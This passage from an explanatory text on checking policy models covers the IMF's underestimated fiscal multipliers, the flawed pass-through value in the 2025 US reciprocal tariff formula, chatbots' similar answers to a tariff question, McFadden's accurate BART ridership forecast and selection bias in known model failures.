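A model can also be wrong because of a false assumption, which checking the arithmetic won't reveal. After the financial crisis of 2008, many European governments cut spending and raised taxes to reduce their deficits. The effect on the economy depended on the fiscal multiplier, here the fall in output for each euro of cuts or tax rises. Forecasters at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had generally assumed a multiplier of about 0.5. The public saw the resulting growth forecasts, usually as a single figure to one decimal place, but not the assumption.

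The assumption matters a great deal to a government trying to reduce its debt. Suppose debt is 100 per cent of GDP and the government cuts spending by 3 per cent of GDP. If we ignore the lost tax revenue, debt falls to 97 per cent of the old GDP. With a multiplier of 0.5, output falls by 1.5 per cent and the debt ratio falls to 98.5 per cent. With a multiplier of 1.6, output falls by 4.8 per cent and the ratio rises to 101.9 per cent in the first year.

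Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, tested the assumption by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Blanchard was then the IMF's chief economist. For each country they fitted

growth error = α + β × planned cuts + remainder.

The growth error is actual growth minus forecast growth, and planned cuts are the deficit reduction that forecasters expected, as a share of GDP. The constant α captures anything that pushed growth below forecast in every country. If forecasters used the right multiplier, countries with large planned cuts should have done no worse against their forecasts than countries with small ones, so β should be about zero.

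For 26 European economies in 2010 and 2011, β was about −1.1, meaning that each extra percentage point of planned cuts went with growth about 1.1 points below forecast. Adding 1.1 to the assumed multiplier of 0.5 gives about 1.6, though Blanchard and Leigh's first version of the analysis, which the IMF published in October 2012, gave a range of 0.9 to 1.7. The relation was weaker in later years. Blanchard and Leigh suggest that forecasters may have learned from their errors and that multipliers may have become smaller.

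Critics disputed the cause of the errors. According to CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasting agency, the OECD argued that the result depended on including Greece. The OECD attributed the errors more to another assumption, that the euro crisis would ease. This objection is serious because the countries that planned the deepest cuts were often those with the worst debt crises, much as sicker patients received larger doses in the AI Clinician's data. Blanchard and Leigh answered that the relation held when they used methods that reduce the influence of unusual countries, and when they accounted for other signs of a debt crisis. They called a higher multiplier a "natural interpretation" of the errors, which is about as much as the data support. There is fairly strong evidence that forecasters underestimated the damage early in the crisis, but weaker evidence for any exact multiplier.

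The first published analysis came about two and a half years after the spring 2010 forecasts. Blanchard and Leigh needed forecasts, planned cuts and outcomes for many countries. The IMF had already published most of this data, so an outsider could have run the same comparison. It would have been impossible with a single country, because one disappointing year has too many possible explanations.

The ministry could check its own estimate of deadweight in this way. Suppose it forecasts employment in each region assuming 70 per cent deadweight, when the true figure is 90. Every 1,000 subsidised hires will add 100 jobs instead of the expected 300, so a region with 1,000 hires will fall 200 jobs short of its forecast and one with 3,000 will fall 600 short. A recession that hits every region equally would not produce this pattern, but one that hits hardest where the ministry spends most on subsidies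 would. This is the same difficulty as with Greece.

### The "reciprocal tariff" formula

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs of 10 to 50 per cent on imports from almost every country. *How Are Trump's Tariff Rates Calculated* (2025) reports that White House officials told reporters the president's Council of Economic Advisers had calculated the figures using well-established methods. The Office of the US Trade Representative set out the method in *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations* and described the rates as "reciprocal and fair".

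The aim was to find the tariff on each country that would eliminate the US trade deficit with it. Let m be US imports from the country and x be US exports to it. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. A tariff of τ raises the price that importers pay by φτ. The pass-through φ is 1 if foreign sellers keep their prices unchanged, and 0 if they cut them enough to absorb the whole tariff.
2. Imports fall by ε per cent for each 1 per cent rise in their price, so they fall by εφτm in total.
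3. The deficit disappears when this fall equals m − x. Therefore τ = (m − x) / (εφm).

USTR set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. These multiply to 1, so the formula reduces to the deficit divided by imports. If the United States imports 100 million dollars of goods from a country and sells it 50 million, the formula gives 50 per cent. The government then halved the result and applied a minimum of 10 per cent, so this country would face a tariff of 25 per cent. By the next day, the financial writer James Surowiecki had worked out the ratio from the announced rates.

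For the pass-through, USTR cited *Tariff Pass-Through at the Border and at the Store* (Cavallo, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021). The paper studied the US tariffs of 2018 and 2019 and estimated that a 20 per cent tariff raised the price importers paid by 18.9 per cent, a pass-through of 0.945. It also found that prices at two large retailers rose by only 0.7 per cent. USTR referred to this low retail pass-through, although its formula uses import prices.

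*President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025), by economists at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, recalculates the tariffs with 0.945 in the formula and everything else unchanged. The resulting tariffs are roughly a quarter of the announced rates, before the minimum is applied.

| Country | Announced tariff | Tariff with a pass-through of 0.945 |
|---|---|---|
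| Lesotho | 50% | 13.2% |
| Cambodia | 49% | 13.0% |
| Vietnam | 46% | 12.2% |
| China | 34% | 10% (the minimum) |
| European Union | 20% | 10% (the minimum) |

No country's rate would have been above 14 per cent. The economists needed only USTR's explanation and the study it cited, both public, and they published their recalculation two days after the announcement. Brent Neiman, who co-wrote the study, agreed with them. In *The Trump White House cited my research to justify tariffs* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025), he wrote that he would have used about 95 per cent and did not know where 25 per cent had come from.

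AEI's *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025) quotes an anonymous White House official who defended the choice by arguing that people choose between cars based on retail prices. The official added that a value of 2 for ε might be more reasonable than 4, and that this would have doubled the tariffs.

Neither argument justifies the published rates. USTR defined φ as the response of import prices to tariffs, and took ε from research on how imports respond to import prices. A version based on retail prices would need a different ε, and also a different φ, because a 0.7 per cent rise from a 20 per cent tariff is a pass-through of 0.035, not 0.25. With that φ and ε still at 4, the country in the example would face a tariff of 357 per cent before halving. With the official's value of 2 for ε and 0.945 for φ, the tariffs would be about 53 per cent of those announced.

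Later price data also support the critics. Gopinath and Neiman (2025), in *The Incidence of Tariffs*, estimated a pass-through of 94 per cent for the 2025 tariffs, although they note that a longer period might give a lower figure. Their new estimate for 2018 and 2019 was 80 per cent. Both had worked on the study that USTR cited, so they aren't independent of it, but the 2025 data are new. Even a pass-through of 80 per cent would cut the formula's tariffs to less than a third of their size.

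Nobody can use outcomes to test whether the announced tariffs would have balanced trade, because the government never applied them in that form for long. It revised the rates repeatedly, and exemptions and delays reduced what importers paid. In September 2025 the official average rate was 27.4 per cent, but Gopinath and Neiman calculated that importers were paying 14.1 per cent.

USTR also assumed that the tariffs' effects on exchange rates and the wider economy were small enough to ignore. But Neiman pointed out that a tariff on Japanese car parts could increase imports from Mexico, and that other countries could retaliate against US exports. He also rejected the goal of balancing trade with each country separately. He saw nothing unfair in Americans spending more on Sri Lankan clothing than Sri Lankans spend on American medicines and turbines. Correcting the pass-through, φ, would not settle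 this disagreement about the objective.

It was also unclear who was responsible for the formula. The chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers said that someone else in the administration had suggested it, another senior adviser pointed to USTR, and the Treasury secretary denied being involved. Confino (2025), in *Trump’s tariff formula used the wrong value in its calculations*, reports that an AEI economist accused the government of manipulating the calculation to get high tariffs. Two of the formula's values cancel exactly, which suggests that somebody may have chosen them to fit a simpler rule but doesn't prove it.

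### What is known about chatbots and the tariffs

Some people suspected that the formula had come from a chatbot. For *Trump's new tariff math looks a lot like ChatGPT's*, an article on the technology site The Verge, Preston asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for "an easy way" to calculate tariffs that would bring each trade deficit to zero. All four proposed essentially the same ratio as the government's, and Grok and Claude suggested halving it. All four also warned about complications, and Gemini's warning was the longest.

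This shows only that four chatbots gave similar answers to a particular question. Preston wrote that it was unknown whether any official had asked one. Later reports can omit that qualification. For example, Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, described the same article as claiming that chatbots had recommended the formula to Trump's team.

The resemblance has a simpler explanation, since anyone who wants an easy tariff rule based on the trade deficit is likely to think of dividing the deficit by imports. The test also took place after the announcement, so a chatbot that could search the web might have found the formula online. The more useful lesson for an overseer is that agreement among the four chatbots was no evidence that the goal was sensible or that a simple method was good enough, because Preston's question had specified both.

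### A forecast that was right

Confident models can also be right. In the early 1970s, official forecasters predicted that BART, a new railway around San Francisco, would carry 15 per cent of journeys to work. The economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues predicted 6.3 per cent. After the railway opened, its share was 6.2 per cent.

McFadden's team had surveyed commuters before the railway was available to them. They used the answers to estimate how much people cared about the cost of a journey and the time it took. In the simplest version of their model, each way of travelling gets a score V, and the probability that a person takes the train is

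P(train) = e^V(train) / [e^V(car) + e^V(bus) + e^V(train)].

If the scores are 2 for the car, 0 for the bus and −0.5 for the train, the train's share is 6.7 per cent. The team could predict the use of a railway that did not yet exist by working out its score from the planned fares and travel times. Todd and Wolpin later applied a similar approach to Mexico's school subsidy.

The official forecast and McFadden's were both precise numbers, so an overseer couldn't have used precision to tell which was right. The overseer could have learned more by asking how each method worked and whether it could reproduce the choices commuters were already making. McFadden later said his team had been lucky to come so close, given their margin of error. One accurate forecast is good evidence that his method was better than the official one, but not that it would usually be right to within a tenth of a point.

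### Known errors are a selected sample

These cases show how models can fail, but not how often. People know about them because the claims were famous, somebody was suspicious enough to check, and the error could be found. If Reinhart and Rogoff had refused to share their spreadsheet, critics might still be arguing about why the public data gave a different answer. McFadden's forecast is also a selected case, because people retell it for its accuracy.

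Selection also distorts which kinds of error seem common. Suppose governments act on 1,000 confident recommendations. An input is wrong in 100 of them, and the adviser has overlooked a better policy in another 200. Critics find 20 of the wrong inputs but none of the overlooked policies, because nobody tried those policies and saw them succeed. The true failure rate is 30 per cent, and two thirds of the failures are overlooked policies. Someone who counted only the known failures would put the rate at 2 per cent and blame wrong inputs for all of them.

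Failures can also seem more common than they are if people publicise them and ignore sound analyses. To estimate a failure rate, an overseer would have to choose past recommendations at random, before knowing how they turned out, and apply the same checks to all of them. A ministry could rerun a random sample of its AI adviser's analyses, as well as the ones that look suspicious. The estimated rate would still include only the kinds of error that the checks can detect.

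### Which check caught each error

| Case | Part of the claim that failed | Check that caught it | What the critics needed | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt above 90% of GDP | The average growth rate behind the predicted outcomes | Rerunning the calculation | The authors' working spreadsheet | Over three years |
| IMF forecasts | The multiplier behind the predicted outcomes | Comparing forecasts with outcomes | Forecasts and results for many countries | About two and a half years |
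| Reciprocal tariffs | The pass-through behind the predicted outcomes (critics also disputed the objective) | Reading the cited source | The published method and the study it cited | Two days |

Different errors require different checks. Rerunning the IMF's forecasts would have produced the same numbers, because the error was not in the arithmetic. A government could not have discovered the faulty spreadsheet formula by comparing its own growth with Reinhart and Rogoff's average. Reading the cited source was by far the fastest check, and the only one that found an error before most of the policy took effect. But finding the error early was not enough to correct the decision, because the government kept its policy formula anyway.

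Each check found a wrong input, but none showed which policy was best. Correcting average growth from −0.1 to 2.2 per cent removes one argument for rapid spending cuts, but it does not show when a heavily indebted government should make them. A multiplier of 1.6 means that cuts reduce output more than forecasters thought, but delay also does harm if investors stop lending. The economists at AEI did not recommend a 13.2 per cent tariff on Lesotho, and they thought the formula had no basis in economic theory. Even McFadden's forecast could not show by itself whether San Francisco should have bought more buses instead.

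Likewise, a critic could refute the claim made by the ministry's adviser by showing that deadweight is above 80 per cent, but that would not show whether public works would have beaten both the subsidy and training.
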